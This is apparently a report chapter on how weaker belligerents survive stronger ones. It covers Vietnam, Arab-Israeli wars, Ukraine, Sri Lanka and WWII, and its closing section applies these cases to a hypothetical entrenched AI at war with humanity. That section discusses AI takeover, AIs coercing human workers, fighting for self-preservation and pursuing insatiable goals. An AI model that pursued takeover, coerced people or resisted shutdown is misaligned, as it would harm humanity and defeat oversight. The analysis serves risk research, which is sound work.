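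The North was also hard to cut off. American mines closed its main port in May 1972, and economic aid fell by about two-fifths that year. Military deliveries still rose, because North Vietnam shared a land border with China, one of its suppliers. Chinese engineers built a temporary pipeline 159 km long, which had carried more than 41 million gallons of fuel by February 1973.

South Vietnam also had a patron, the United States, which gave it $700 million in military aid in the 1975 fiscal year, compared with roughly $400 million for the North in 1974. The CIA and DIA analysts called this comparison misleading. The South needed about twice as many soldiers as the North had in South Vietnam, because it had to defend towns and roads everywhere while the North chose where to attack. The South's equipment also cost more, as did shipping it across the Pacific. The North received more economic aid,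 nearly $1.2 billion in 1974 compared with about $700 million for the South, though high food and oil prices inflated the North's figure.

The North and South Vietnamese armies both depended on other countries' industries, and the South lost after its supply became unreliable. This is good evidence that supply mattered, though a shortage of shells was not the only reason the South collapsed in 1975.

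Patrons usually want something in return for their help. China opposed negotiations with the Americans, and when Hanoi opened talks in 1968 anyway, Beijing began to reduce its aid. Deliveries of artillery fell from 7,087 pieces in 1968 to 2,212 in 1970, and the last Chinese troops left that July. Heavy fighting had also declined after the Tet offensive, so Beijing's displeasure was probably not the only reason for the cuts. Beijing raised its aid again while it improved relations with Washington, partly to reassure Hanoi that China would not betray it. Xiao and Zhang found no evidence that any of this changed how Hanoi ran the war.

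Hanoi probably owed much of its independence to having two rival patrons. Radchenko's *The Vietnam War and the Sino-Soviet Split* describes how Beijing and Moscow each wanted to prove that it was the more credible ally. If either had stopped sending aid, it would have lost North Vietnam to the other.

### The airlifts of October 1973

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, both sides used up ammunition and tanks far faster than they had planned. The Soviet Union began flying supplies to Egypt and Syria on 9 October. It moved about 12,500 to 15,000 tons by air, more than half of it to Syria, and about 63,000 tons by sea before the end of the month.

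The American military airlift to Israel began on 14 October and ended a month later. It delivered 22,395 tons in 566 flights, but only 8,755 tons, or 39%, arrived before the fighting stopped on about 24 October. When the first large transport landed, Israeli troops had already driven the Syrians back beyond their starting line, and they defeated Egypt's main tank attack in Sinai that same day. The airlift's deliveries cannot explain those results.

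The promise of an airlift may have helped Israel before the cargo arrived. On 9 October President Nixon agreed to replace Israel's losses. Israeli commanders could then fire shells and risk aircraft that they might otherwise have saved for a longer war. Nobody can say how cautious they would have been without the promise, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Even so, the tonnage delivered by a given day understates the value of a reliable patron.

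In the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria received at least three times as much Soviet cargo as the American airlift brought to Israel, but they still lost ground. The Soviet Union was largely replacing equipment they had already lost, as it had for North Vietnam the year before. Like the Dupuy Institute's count, this is a reason to be wary of judging the effect of aid by its volume.

The airlift also depended on countries that were not fighting. Most of America's European allies refused to let the transports land, and the route worked because Portugal allowed them to refuel in the Azores.

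Unlike Hanoi, Israel had only one patron that could supply it on this scale. By the last days of the war, Israeli troops had encircled Egypt's Third Army. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might send Soviet forces unilaterally, and the United States raised its military alert level. Washington also pressed Israel to let food and water through to the trapped army, and Israel gave way. The Soviet threat to intervene protected Egypt after Soviet supplies had failed to, and it worked partly because Israel depended on the United States.

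### Ukraine since 2022

Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia had about 3.5 times as many people as Ukraine and 4.5 times as many active troops. That gives a material power ratio of about 8:1 by Arreguín-Toft's formula. Russia's GDP was about nine times Ukraine's.

Foreign aid has made the two sides much closer than those ratios suggest. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in 2023 Russia spent $109 billion on its military and Ukraine $65 billion, or 59% as much. Ukraine also received at least $35 billion in military aid, which brought its total to 91% of Russia's spending. Ukraine's own military spending also depended partly on foreign money, which helped pay for pensions and public salaries while Ukraine spent its taxes on the army. A dollar buys more weapons and soldiers in Russia than in the West, so the real gap was wider than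 91% implies, but still far smaller than 8:1.

Foreign governments had allocated €267 billion in aid to Ukraine by the end of 2024, according to the Kiel Institute, a German research centre that tracks the aid. Over three years, this came to almost €90 billion a year, or about half of Ukraine's annual GDP before the war. Roughly half of the aid was military. Europe had provided €132 billion and the United States €114 billion.

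Most of this came after Ukraine had survived the most dangerous weeks. Its troops stopped the advance on Kyiv in March 2022 with mainly Soviet-designed artillery and armour, before Western governments had sent heavy weapons in quantity. They already had Western anti-tank missiles, training and intelligence, but they also benefited from a poor Russian plan and an invasion force that was small for a country of Ukraine's size. Outside supply better explains how Ukraine could keep fighting for years while using far more ammunition than it could produce.

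The effect of American support was partly visible when Congress delayed a large aid package from the autumn of 2023 until April 2024. Ukrainian gunners rationed their shells, and Russian troops took the town of Avdiivka in February. Russia had been attacking there since October and accepted very heavy losses, so the shortage may have hastened the town's fall more than caused it. The front did not collapse before Congress approved about $61 billion.

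In March 2025 the new Trump administration stopped military deliveries and intelligence sharing for about a week while it pressed Kyiv to negotiate. The United States had used the same leverage on Israel in 1973. The United States allocated almost no new aid that year, but from July it sold weapons for Ukraine that European governments paid for. Those governments also increased their own aid, and in December the European Union agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for the next two years. Europe could replace American funding more easily than American air-defence missiles and intelligence, which it could not produce in the same quantity.

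Russia had outside suppliers as well. North Korea sent it millions of shells and, from late 2024, thousands of soldiers, and Iran provided the design for Russia's most common attack drone. Russia's nuclear weapons made Ukraine's supporters cautious about what they sent and unwilling to send troops to fight. But the threat of a wider war restrained Russia too, and it bombed depots and railways inside Ukraine but not the hub in south-eastern Poland through which much of the aid passed.

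At the start of 2026 Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine. It had taken less than 1% of the country in the previous year, and US-led talks had not produced a ceasefire. Ukraine's artillery was still firing after nearly four years of war, whereas Finland's had run out of ammunition after 105 days. Ukraine still had its government and most of its territory, so it had survived in the sense used for Finland, though the war was not over.

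### The Tamil Tigers' supply ships

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, fought from the early 1980s for a separate state in the north and east of Sri Lanka. India at first trained and armed Tamil militants, then sent troops who ended up fighting the Tigers, and banned the movement in 1992. The Tigers kept fighting without a state sponsor. RAND's *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (2001) noted that diasporas had been particularly important in sustaining several strong insurgencies, and the Tigers were one of the clearest examples. Tamils abroad gave money, not always willingly, and agents used it to buy weapons around the world.

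The Tamil Tigers had no land border with a friendly country. Their own cargo ships carried weapons and waited far out in the Indian Ocean while smaller boats took the cargo ashore. These shipments gave them enough artillery and ammunition to hold territory and fight conventional battles.

In 2006 and 2007 the Sri Lankan navy found and sank about eight of these ships, some well over 1,000 km from Sri Lanka. American and Indian intelligence reportedly helped to locate them. The Tigers could not easily replace the ships, because Canada and the European Union had listed the group as a terrorist organisation in 2006, which made it harder for it to raise money. The Tigers' artillery ran short of shells as the army closed in from several directions. In May 2009 the army destroyed the last Tiger forces on a small strip of coast.

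North Vietnam's supplies had been much safer than the Tamil Tigers'. The Americans hesitated for years to mine its main port, partly because Soviet ships used it, and after they mined it, supplies could still come by rail from China. The Sri Lankan navy could sink the Tigers' ships without risking war with another country, because the diaspora that paid for their weapons, unlike a state, could not threaten to intervene.

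The Tigers were losing for other reasons too. In 2004 their commander in the east, known as Karuna, broke away with several thousand fighters and later sided with the government. The army grew rapidly and bought weapons from China and Pakistan, so the government's supply improved as the Tigers lost theirs. The government also ignored foreign appeals for a ceasefire in the last months of the war, when as many as 40,000 civilians may have died, according to a United Nations panel. The loss of the ships probably made the defeat quicker and more complete, but the Tigers might have lost to that army even with better supplies.

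## Operational skill: Israel in 1967 and 1973

Egypt and Syria received far more cargo than Israel during the October 1973 war and still lost ground, so supply does not explain the outcome. The usual explanation is operational skill, the ability to get better combat results from the same forces through planning, training, command and timing.

Better equipment, surprise and high morale also make each soldier more effective, so a lopsided victory doesn't prove that the winner was more skilful. A state can buy better tanks, and it may achieve surprise only because its enemy was careless. In practice, skill is hard to separate from these advantages, since good staffs plan for surprise and well-trained troops tend to trust each other. Israel is a useful case because it fought mostly the same opponents in both wars, but surprised them in 1967 and was surprised by them in 1973.

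### How much skill a smaller force needs

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published two simple models of combat. A Russian, M. Osipov, worked out similar equations independently.

Lanchester's linear law describes fights in which each soldier can engage only one opponent at a time, as with spearmen, so extra soldiers have to wait their turn. It also covers blind fire into an area, because a larger force gives each shell more people to hit. The square law describes aimed fire at a distance, where every soldier can shoot at any enemy. The larger side then benefits twice, because it fires more shots and the enemy has to spread its shots over more targets.

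Let A and B be the number of soldiers on each side, and let a and b be the effectiveness of each soldier on those sides. The rates at which the two sides lose soldiers, and the condition for an even fight, are:

- Linear law: dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB, with an even fight when aA = bB
- Square law: dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA, with an even fight when aA² = bB²

If 300 soldiers fight 100 equally good ones until the smaller force is gone, the larger force loses 100 under the linear law. Under the square law, it ends with √(300² − 100²), or about 283 soldiers, so it loses 17. The table shows how many times as effective as an enemy soldier each soldier on the smaller side must be for an even fight. Some analysts use an exponent of 1.5 because real battles mix the two kinds of fighting.

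| Outnumbered by | Linear law | Exponent of 1.5 | Square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3:1 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 |
| 10:1 | 10 | 32 | 100 |

Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, repeats a Finnish saying that one Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, which implies that a Russian force more than ten times as large would still win. Under the square law, Finns that good could have held off only about three times their number.

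Both laws assume that all of each force fights from the start, that nobody retreats or receives reinforcements, and that each soldier's effectiveness stays constant. Real battles break all of these assumptions. On the Raate road, for example, most of the Soviet column could not reach the fighting. Armies usually retreat or fall apart long before the enemy has killed everyone, so a blow that wrecks their command can defeat them with few deaths. The laws are more useful for showing what a smaller side must avoid than for predicting who will win.

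Under the square law, a smaller force must avoid facing the whole enemy at once. Suppose it meets three enemy forces, each its own size. If they arrive together, its soldiers need to be nine times as effective as the enemy's, because the combined force counts as 3² = 9. If they arrive one after another, three times is enough, because they count as 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. Good planning and timing can therefore reduce how much better the smaller side's soldiers need to be.

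### The air strike of 5 June 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt at the end of the month. Israel called up its reserves and decided to strike first.

The table compares Israel with the Arab states. Its population figures are approximate and cover Egypt, Syria and Jordan, as do the troops.

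| | Israel | Arab states | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 2.7 million | 39 million | 14:1 |
| Troops | 264,000 | 290,000 | 1.1:1 |
| Tanks | 800 | 2,500 | 3.1:1 |
| Combat aircraft | 250–300 | 800 | about 3:1 |

Some estimates put the Arab total as high as 465,000 troops, which would make the ratio 1.8:1. Either way, the gap in soldiers was far smaller than the gap in population. Israel had put almost 10% of its people in uniform, compared with about 0.5% in Egypt. Israel could not keep that up for long, because the reservists were also its workforce.

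Early on 5 June Israel sent out nearly all its combat aircraft, keeping only about a dozen to defend its skies. The attacking aircraft flew low over the Mediterranean in radio silence, then turned south towards Egypt. They reached their targets at 7:45 a.m. Israeli time, when Egypt's dawn patrols had landed and many of its officers were still on their way to work.

Israel was also lucky. Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, who commanded Egypt's forces, was flying to Sinai that morning, so the air defences had orders to hold their fire. A Jordanian radar station spotted the attackers and sent a warning, but Egypt had just changed its codes and couldn't read the message.

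The first aircraft over each base dropped bombs designed to break up concrete runways. This trapped the Egyptian aircraft on the ground, where the Israelis destroyed them with cannon fire. The first wave destroyed nearly 200, and a second wave about two hours later destroyed roughly 100 more. Syria and Jordan then attacked Israel from the air, and Israeli aircraft bombed their bases too. Estimates of Arab aircraft losses range from 372 to about 450, most of them on the first day. Israel lost 36 to 48 in the whole war.

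Surprise explains why the Egyptian aircraft were on the ground, but the scale of the damage depended on years of practice. Israeli ground crews could refuel and rearm an aircraft in less than ten minutes, so each plane could fly up to four missions a day, compared with one or two in the Arab air forces. At those rates, 200 Israeli aircraft could fly as many missions as 400 to 800 Arab ones. Lanchester's equations do not describe an attack on parked aircraft well, because they assume that both sides are shooting.

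### The ground war of 1967

Egypt had about 100,000 men and more than 900 tanks in Sinai. Israel attacked with roughly 70,000 men and 700 tanks in three divisions. One broke through near the coast. Another, under Ariel Sharon, attacked the fortified crossroads at Abu Ageila on the first night. Its infantry walked through the dunes and entered the trenches from the side, while helicopters landed paratroopers near the Egyptian artillery and tanks and guns attacked from the front. The third division advanced between the other two, over sand the Egyptians had thought impassable.

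On 6 June Amer ordered a general retreat to the Suez Canal without a proper plan. Much of the Egyptian army was still intact, but it had to cross open desert without air cover. Israeli tanks raced ahead to block the mountain passes, and aircraft attacked the columns stuck there. Israeli troops reached the canal within about two days. Because so much of the damage came after Amer's order, Egypt's losses reflect the failure of its command as well as the quality of Israeli troops.

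Israel also benefited from fighting its enemies largely one at a time. Jordan entered the war on the first day and had lost East Jerusalem and the West Bank by 7 June. Syria mostly shelled Israeli villages from the Golan Heights until 9 June, when Israel attacked and took the heights in two days. The three Arab armies together had more tanks and aircraft than Israel, but they never fought as a single force.

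By 10 June Israel had occupied about 70,000 square kilometres, more than three times its own area. It had lost 776 to 983 dead, while Egypt, Syria and Jordan had lost about 11,500 to 18,200 dead and missing.

### The surprise of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked on the afternoon of 6 October 1973, on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israeli intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. It therefore took the build-up for an exercise. A reliable warning arrived only the night before the attack. Israel began calling up its reserves that morning, but Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected a pre-emptive air strike, partly because Israel would need American support.

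President Anwar Sadat of Egypt planned a limited attack to break the diplomatic deadlock, as he did not expect to reconquer Sinai by force. His army would seize a strip along the east bank of the Suez Canal and stay under the protection of its anti-aircraft missiles. The Egyptians had rehearsed the crossing for years. On the first day 32,000 infantry crossed, while engineers used water pumps to wash gaps in the Israeli sand rampart. About 500 Israelis held the forts along the canal. By 8 October Egypt had 90,000 men and 980 tanks on the east bank.

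Israeli armour counterattacked as it had in 1967, often without enough infantry or artillery. Egyptian infantry with guided anti-tank missiles and rocket launchers destroyed many of the tanks. In the first three days in Sinai, Israel had about 950 men killed and lost 400 to 500 tanks, some of which it later repaired. Egypt had lost only about 280 men and 20 tanks in the crossing. Gawrych (1996), in a US Army study, argues that the decisive victory of 1967 had become a burden to Israeli commanders, who clung to its lessons and were slow to see that the situation had changed.

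The Israeli air force could not come to the rescue as it had six years earlier. Egypt had about 150 missile batteries, 62 of them near the front. On 7 October the air force began an operation against the Egyptian missiles, then broke it off to help on the Golan. There it attacked the Syrian batteries using old information about their positions. It destroyed one battery, damaged another and suffered heavy aircraft losses.

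### The Golan and the canal

Syria attacked on the Golan with most of its 1,200 tanks against about 180 Israeli ones. It broke through in the southern Golan and nearly reached the edge of the heights above the Sea of Galilee. Israeli reservists went into battle in small groups as soon as they could get their tanks started, sometimes without the crews they had trained with.

In the north, about 100 Israeli tanks held a valley against roughly 500 Syrian tanks and other vehicles for four days. The Israelis lost 60 to 80 tanks and vehicles, while the Syrians lost 260 to 300 tanks. The Syrians withdrew just as the defence was about to collapse. At odds of 5:1, the square law would require the defenders to be 25 times as effective as the attackers, and nobody believes they were. The defenders fired from prepared ramps that hid most of each tank, and an anti-tank ditch slowed the Syrians, who attacked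 in successive waves. Israeli gunnery was excellent, but the ground and the timing of the attacks reduced the odds the defenders faced.

By 10 October the Israelis had pushed the Syrians back to the old line, and they then advanced towards Damascus. On 14 October Egypt sent its tanks forward, partly to relieve Syria. The tanks moved beyond most of their missile cover, and Egypt lost more than 200 of them. The next night Sharon's division attacked through a gap between Egypt's two armies and reached the canal. After the division crossed, Israeli tanks destroyed three missile bases on the west bank. The air force had been unable to deal with these missiles itself, and it could now operate more freely.

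By the final ceasefire, Israel had trapped Egypt's Third Army on the east bank of the Suez Canal. Israel held about 1,600 square kilometres west of the canal and 500 more in Syria, while Egypt held about 1,200 square kilometres on the east bank.

| | June 1967 | October 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 days | 19 days |
| Side that achieved surprise | Israel | Egypt and Syria |
| Israeli dead | 776–983 | 2,500–2,800 |
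| Arab dead | 11,500–18,200 | 8,000–18,500 |
| Arab dead for each Israeli | 12–23 | 3–7 |

The figures for Arab losses are uncertain, and those for 1967 include the missing, but the ratio of losses was clearly much less favourable to Israel in 1973. Skill seems to explain only part of the 1967 result. The 1973 war is stronger evidence of Israeli skill, because Israel was taken by surprise and faced a better-prepared enemy, yet still inflicted heavier losses than it suffered.

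Israel lost about 0.08% of its population in the 19 days of the 1973 war, roughly four times the share the United States lost in battle in Vietnam. Public anger over the failure to foresee the attack helped force Meir from office in 1974. Egypt turned a military defeat into a political gain. It signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979 and had recovered all of Sinai by 1982, except for a small disputed area that it got back in 1989. The treaty also benefited Israel by removing its strongest opponent from any future coalition. Syria recovered only a small part of the Golan.

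### Dupuy's estimates

Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and military historian, tried to measure how much better one army fought than another. He estimated each side's combat power from its weapons and numbers, adjusted for conditions such as terrain and posture, and compared the expected result with the actual one. If a side did better than expected, he attributed the difference to its combat effectiveness value.

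Dupuy estimated that Israeli forces in 1967 fought, on average, about as well as Egyptian forces 1.75 times their size, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Measuring Human Factors based upon Casualty Effectiveness* (2019). The Dupuy Institute reports that he also found Israeli ground forces outperformed every Arab army they met in 1967 and 1973, whether attacking or defending and whether they won or lost.

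An advantage of 1.75 is large for an army but small next to a population ratio of 14:1. Under the linear law it would offset a numerical disadvantage of 1.75:1, and under the square law only about 1.3:1. The actual gap in troops in 1967 was similar, between 1.1:1 and 1.8:1. If Dupuy was right, skill could decide the war because Israel had already closed most of the gap in numbers by mobilising so many of its people.

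The value is what remains after Dupuy's model has accounted for everything else. It combines training, leadership and morale with any errors in the model, such as misjudged effects of equipment or surprise. Taylor, an operations researcher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, considered the approach scientifically sound, but said that many others had doubted it because Dupuy documented his mathematics poorly. The estimates also rate an army only against its opponent. The Dupuy Institute points out that we therefore can't use them to judge whether the Israelis fought better than the Germans had in 1943.

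A larger gap in quality can make numbers almost irrelevant within a certain range of odds. *Force Ratios in the Arab-Israeli Wars (1956-1973)* (Lawrence, 2019) adds 15 engagements from the Gulf War of 1991 for comparison. American, British and French forces won all 11 of their engagements, at odds from 0.64:1 to 3.26:1. Iraq lost all four of its attacks, even one at 3:1. But Lawrence calls this a very unusual case, and the coalition also had better equipment and control of the air.

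### Whether Israel was the weaker side

Israel had a much smaller population than its enemies and fewer tanks and aircraft. But its enemies lacked the industry to overwhelm it with weapons. Their combined economic output was perhaps two to four times Israel's, depending on how the currencies are converted, and they bought their best weapons from the Soviet Union. Israel bought most of its own from France and later the United States.

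Israel was also about four times as rich per head as its three opponents taken together. On Beckley's later measure of power, which gives extra weight to income per head, the two sides were therefore roughly equal in 1967.

Neither war lasted long enough for the Arab advantage in population to matter much. The United States and the Soviet Union also pressed for a ceasefire each time, so nobody knows how Israel would have coped with a war of several years. The Israeli cases are good evidence that a small, rich country can defeat larger, poorer ones quickly, but much weaker evidence that a country can defeat an enemy with several times as much industry.

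### Wealth as an explanation for skill

Beckley argues that richer countries fight better because the abilities that make an economy productive also make an army effective. A rich country has more technicians to maintain its equipment, more managers to organise supplies and more money for training. Poor countries can buy modern aircraft and tanks but often struggle to keep them working. Civilian equipment also helps directly. In 1973 Israeli milk trucks carried ammunition across the Suez Canal, and the national airline flew in spare parts.

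To test this, Beckley re-ran a study of twentieth-century battles, Biddle and Long's *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, which had attributed the success of democracies mainly to education, good relations between soldiers and civilian leaders, and Western culture. He added income per head to their analysis and measured performance by the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. Richer countries tended to suffer fewer casualties relative to their enemies, even after he accounted for the numbers of troops, tanks, aircraft and guns. Education and most of the cultural differences no longer had a significant effect.

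His main estimate implies that an attacker five times as rich per head as the defender, roughly Israel's position against Egypt, would have a loss ratio 47% lower than an attacker with the same income per head as the defender. This assumes he used natural logarithms. An attacker twice as rich would have a ratio 27% lower. These advantages are worthwhile but wouldn't make up for a very large difference in numbers.

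The estimated advantage of Jewish over Muslim countries, in practice Israel over its Arab enemies, also shrank once Beckley included income, from a loss ratio 54% lower to one 16% lower on the same assumption. The 16% estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect, but it is also consistent with an effect of almost 50%. In a footnote, Beckley reports that when he measured development by steel production or energy use instead of income, development no longer mattered once he included culture, and Israel's advantage became significant again. His conclusion that wealth explains Israel's dominance better than culture therefore depends on how he measures wealth.

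The battle data also come originally from Dupuy's organisation, so Beckley's results and Dupuy's estimates are not independent. Both concern efficiency in battle, which is only one part of winning. In *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, Henderson and Bayer studied who won wars between states and found that relative military capabilities had the largest effect, followed by wealth and then democracy.

### Methods and culture

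In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle sorted existing theories of military power into three groups, which The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) lists as numerical preponderance, technological superiority and force employment. He argued for giving more weight to force employment, meaning how an army uses its forces.

Modern weapons destroy troops who move in the open, so Biddle thinks armies need what he calls the modern system. Small units spread out, use cover and advance while other units fire to suppress the enemy. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together, and commanders keep reserves, defend in depth and concentrate their forces at chosen points. An army that cannot do this exposes its troops to enemy fire, and extra troops may only add to the casualties. Few armies master the system, because it requires long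 training and junior officers who can decide for themselves.

The Sinai fighting of 1973 fits this theory well. On 8 October Israeli tanks attacked without proper infantry and artillery support and lost to dug-in Egyptian infantry with anti-tank weapons. A week later the Israelis were coordinating tanks, infantry and artillery better and began to win. Israel had not grown richer in that week, so wealth can't explain the change. But fresh reserves and Egypt's decision to advance beyond the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles also helped, so better methods were not the only cause of the recovery.

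Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested Biddle's theory in 2012 with new data on how armies had fought in many wars. They found that armies using the modern system were considerably more likely to win. The link may be weaker than such tests suggest, because historians tend to describe winners as well organised and losers as clumsy.

Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, blamed the poor results of Arab armies largely on culture. According to Beckley's summary, Pollack's 1996 dissertation describes weak initiative among junior commanders, poor cooperation between different kinds of troops, bad intelligence and an inability to manoeuvre, but also great individual bravery. The Egyptian army showed some of these features in 1973, when it did very well while following a rehearsed plan and badly once it had to improvise.

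But the Egyptian army's great improvement between the two wars is hard to explain by culture, which changed little in six years. Amer had owed his position largely to his friendship with President Nasser. After the defeat of 1967, Egypt removed him, promoted more competent officers and trained its troops for tasks they could master. This suggests that politics and training had caused many of the army's earlier failures, though culture may still have limited how far it could improve.

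### Germany against Allied output, 1941–45

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and captured about three million Soviet soldiers by the end of the year. Dupuy found that German troops outperformed American and British ones in 1943 and 1944, even when they were losing, and that their advantage over the Soviet army was even greater. Harrison judged that, with equal quantities on both sides, the German and Japanese forces could have beaten their enemies throughout the war. Germany still surrendered in May 1945.

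Harrison divides the war into two periods. Until some point between late 1941 and 1942, strategy and fighting power brought Germany and Japan enormous gains against richer enemies. Once those enemies had survived, a war of attrition began in which they could replace their losses and afford mistakes. The Allies outproduced the Axis in every major category of weapon he lists for 1942–44:

- rifles and combat aircraft, at least 5:2
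- guns and machine guns, 3:1
- tanks, mortars and major warships, 5:1

Outnumbered 5:1 in tanks, the Axis would have needed crews five times as effective as the enemy's to fight on even terms under Lanchester's linear law, and 25 times as effective under his square law. Dupuy estimated that the Israelis in 1967 were less than twice as effective as their opponents.

The economic gap was much smaller than the gap in weapons, and Germany had the economic advantage over the Soviet Union. The ratios below come from Harrison's GDP estimates for the great powers.

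| Year | Allied GDP to Axis GDP | Soviet GDP to German GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4:1 | 1.0:1 |
| 1941 | 2.0:1 | 0.9:1 |
| 1942 | 2.1:1 | 0.7:1 |
| 1943 | 2.3:1 | 0.7:1 |
| 1944 | 3.1:1 | 0.8:1 |

The Soviet Union produced more weapons than Germany from a smaller economy. It moved 44% of its national output from civilian to military use in two years, and its factories made huge numbers of a few standard designs. German industry relied more on skilled craftsmen and frequently improved its designs, which kept output low and costs high until it began to adopt mass production in 1942–43. The Soviet Union also received Allied aid, and Germany had to divide its forces as the British and Americans attacked from the west. Germany was therefore outproduced and defeated partly because it did not turn its large economy into weapons soon enough.

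Germany's advantage in skill also shrank. Harrison writes that the Red Army's fighting power grew during the war, so it could beat Germany with a smaller numerical advantage than the western Allies needed. Egypt had six years between wars to learn from its defeat. The Soviet Union had to learn while fighting, which it could do because it had survived the first months, when German skill mattered most.

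## Would an entrenched AI have limited aims or tire of a war?

A weaker side that cannot win quickly has to hope that its enemy will stop fighting before using its full strength. The Soviet Union could settle for less than all of Finland, and American support for the war in Vietnam faded. It is not obvious that an entrenched AI would accept a partial victory or lose the will to fight.

### An opponent that does not exist

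No entrenched AI exists in 2026. No AI system runs a country's industry or armed forces, and none could last long without people to maintain it. An AI that controlled most of the world's factories, power stations, data centres and weapons could be a single system, many copies of one system, or several systems acting together. One can speak of its aims without taking a view on whether it has feelings. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses "preferences" to summarise what a system reliably does, and one can use "want" and "aim" in the same way.

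In many accounts of how an AI could reach such a position, it has abilities far beyond any human's, for instance in hacking or weapons design. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued that AIs no cleverer than people could also do it, because there could be so many of them. Developing an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky supposed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could then provide 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year.

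That would be about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. The starting number depends heavily on his inputs and falls to 30 million if each copy needs ten times as much computing. But 30 million skilled workers with the same goal would still be formidable.

Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would coordinate against humanity and left the reasons for later essays. His figure also covers only AIs that can do remote work, and leaves out the physical labor needed to mine ore or replace a burnt-out transformer.

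### What AI systems still need people for

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could do without human workers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI research group METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. It would need mines, chip factories, power stations and robots to run them. She guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, but she would like somebody to work out the real number.

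Chips are one of the hardest parts to replace. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a supply chain that relies on ASML for the most advanced lithography machines, on TSMC for much of the manufacturing, and on a few Korean and American firms for fast memory. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AIs on the industry's unwritten knowledge, and that more capable AIs could recover much of it by trial and error.

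An entrenched AI would also need power and repairs. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people run the power stations, so an AI that killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself too. Lee adds that today's robots have poor hands and wear out quickly.

Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how long this will last. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) she called five to ten years plausible. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years.

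An AI that still needed tens of millions of workers could not exterminate humanity without losing them, but it might be able to rule. Lee accepts that an AI could in principle direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes they would refuse. Cotra notes that refusal matters less as the number of workers the AI needs falls, because an AI that needs only a few thousand people might find enough willing collaborators or coerce enough people to work.

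Humans may also depend on the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that once finance, medicine or communications rely on an AI, people may hesitate to switch it off even if they still can. An AI could therefore become entrenched in practice well before it was self-sufficient, and humans would have much more bargaining power while it still needed them.

### The pessimistic argument

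A pessimist could turn Mack's account of why great powers give up into a case against the weaker side:

1. Weaker sides that outlast a much stronger enemy mostly do so because the enemy can afford to stop.
2. Political vulnerability makes the enemy stop, as voters, soldiers or rival leaders turn against the war.
3. An entrenched AI would have no public, conscripts or elections.
4. Its survival might be at stake, in which case it could not afford to stop anyway.
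5. An entrenched AI would therefore fight until it had won.

The claim that weaker belligerents win by outlasting their enemies fits Algeria, Vietnam and, more loosely, Finland. Israel's quick victory in 1967 is an exception, but its enemies lacked the industry to overwhelm it. The historical cases give little reason to expect a weaker side to win or survive against an enemy with far more industry and the will to use it.

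The claim about political vulnerability is weaker. Stalin faced no elections, and there is little sign that the Finnish war threatened his hold on power, yet he scaled back his aims after heavy losses. A ruler can stop fighting because the losses outweigh what victory would gain, even without opposition at home. Even if an AI never grew weary of a war, it could still decide that the war was a bad use of resources.

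Its losses would be lighter than a human government's, though. The Soviet Union lost soldiers in Finland, while an AI would mostly lose machines, which it could replace as fast as its factories allowed. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an automated economy could arm itself without defence workers and with ever fewer soldiers. He compares a state with such an economy to those that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. He is concerned with human rulers, but an AI ruler would depend on people even less.

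An entrenched AI that still relied on human labour would have something like a public, because its workers could strike, work slowly or sabotage equipment. This would be closer to a slave revolt than to an election, but it would still hamper the AI. Only a self-sufficient AI would have no such public.

Whether the AI's survival would be at stake depends on the opponent. If humans can no longer switch it off, then by Mack's logic only the humans are fighting for survival. An aligned challenger that might one day catch up is a more serious threat to the AI. A belligerent can also fight as if its survival were in danger when it could retreat, as North Vietnam did. An AI that had a use for everything humans owned would have a reason to fight even if it didn't feel threatened. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals, which holds that as the AI becomes more capable, each extra unit of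 resources is worth more to it relative to what humans lose by giving it up.

That premise could be false, and an AI with a satiable goal could have limited aims. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes an AI that mainly wants to be safe from human interference. Because machines don't need air or a mild climate, it could build its industry on Mars or elsewhere in space without first dominating the Earth. It would still depend on supplies from Earth for some time, and humans could threaten to cut them off. An AI already entrenched on Earth would have less reason to leave, because it would already have that safety.

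### Could the copies disagree?

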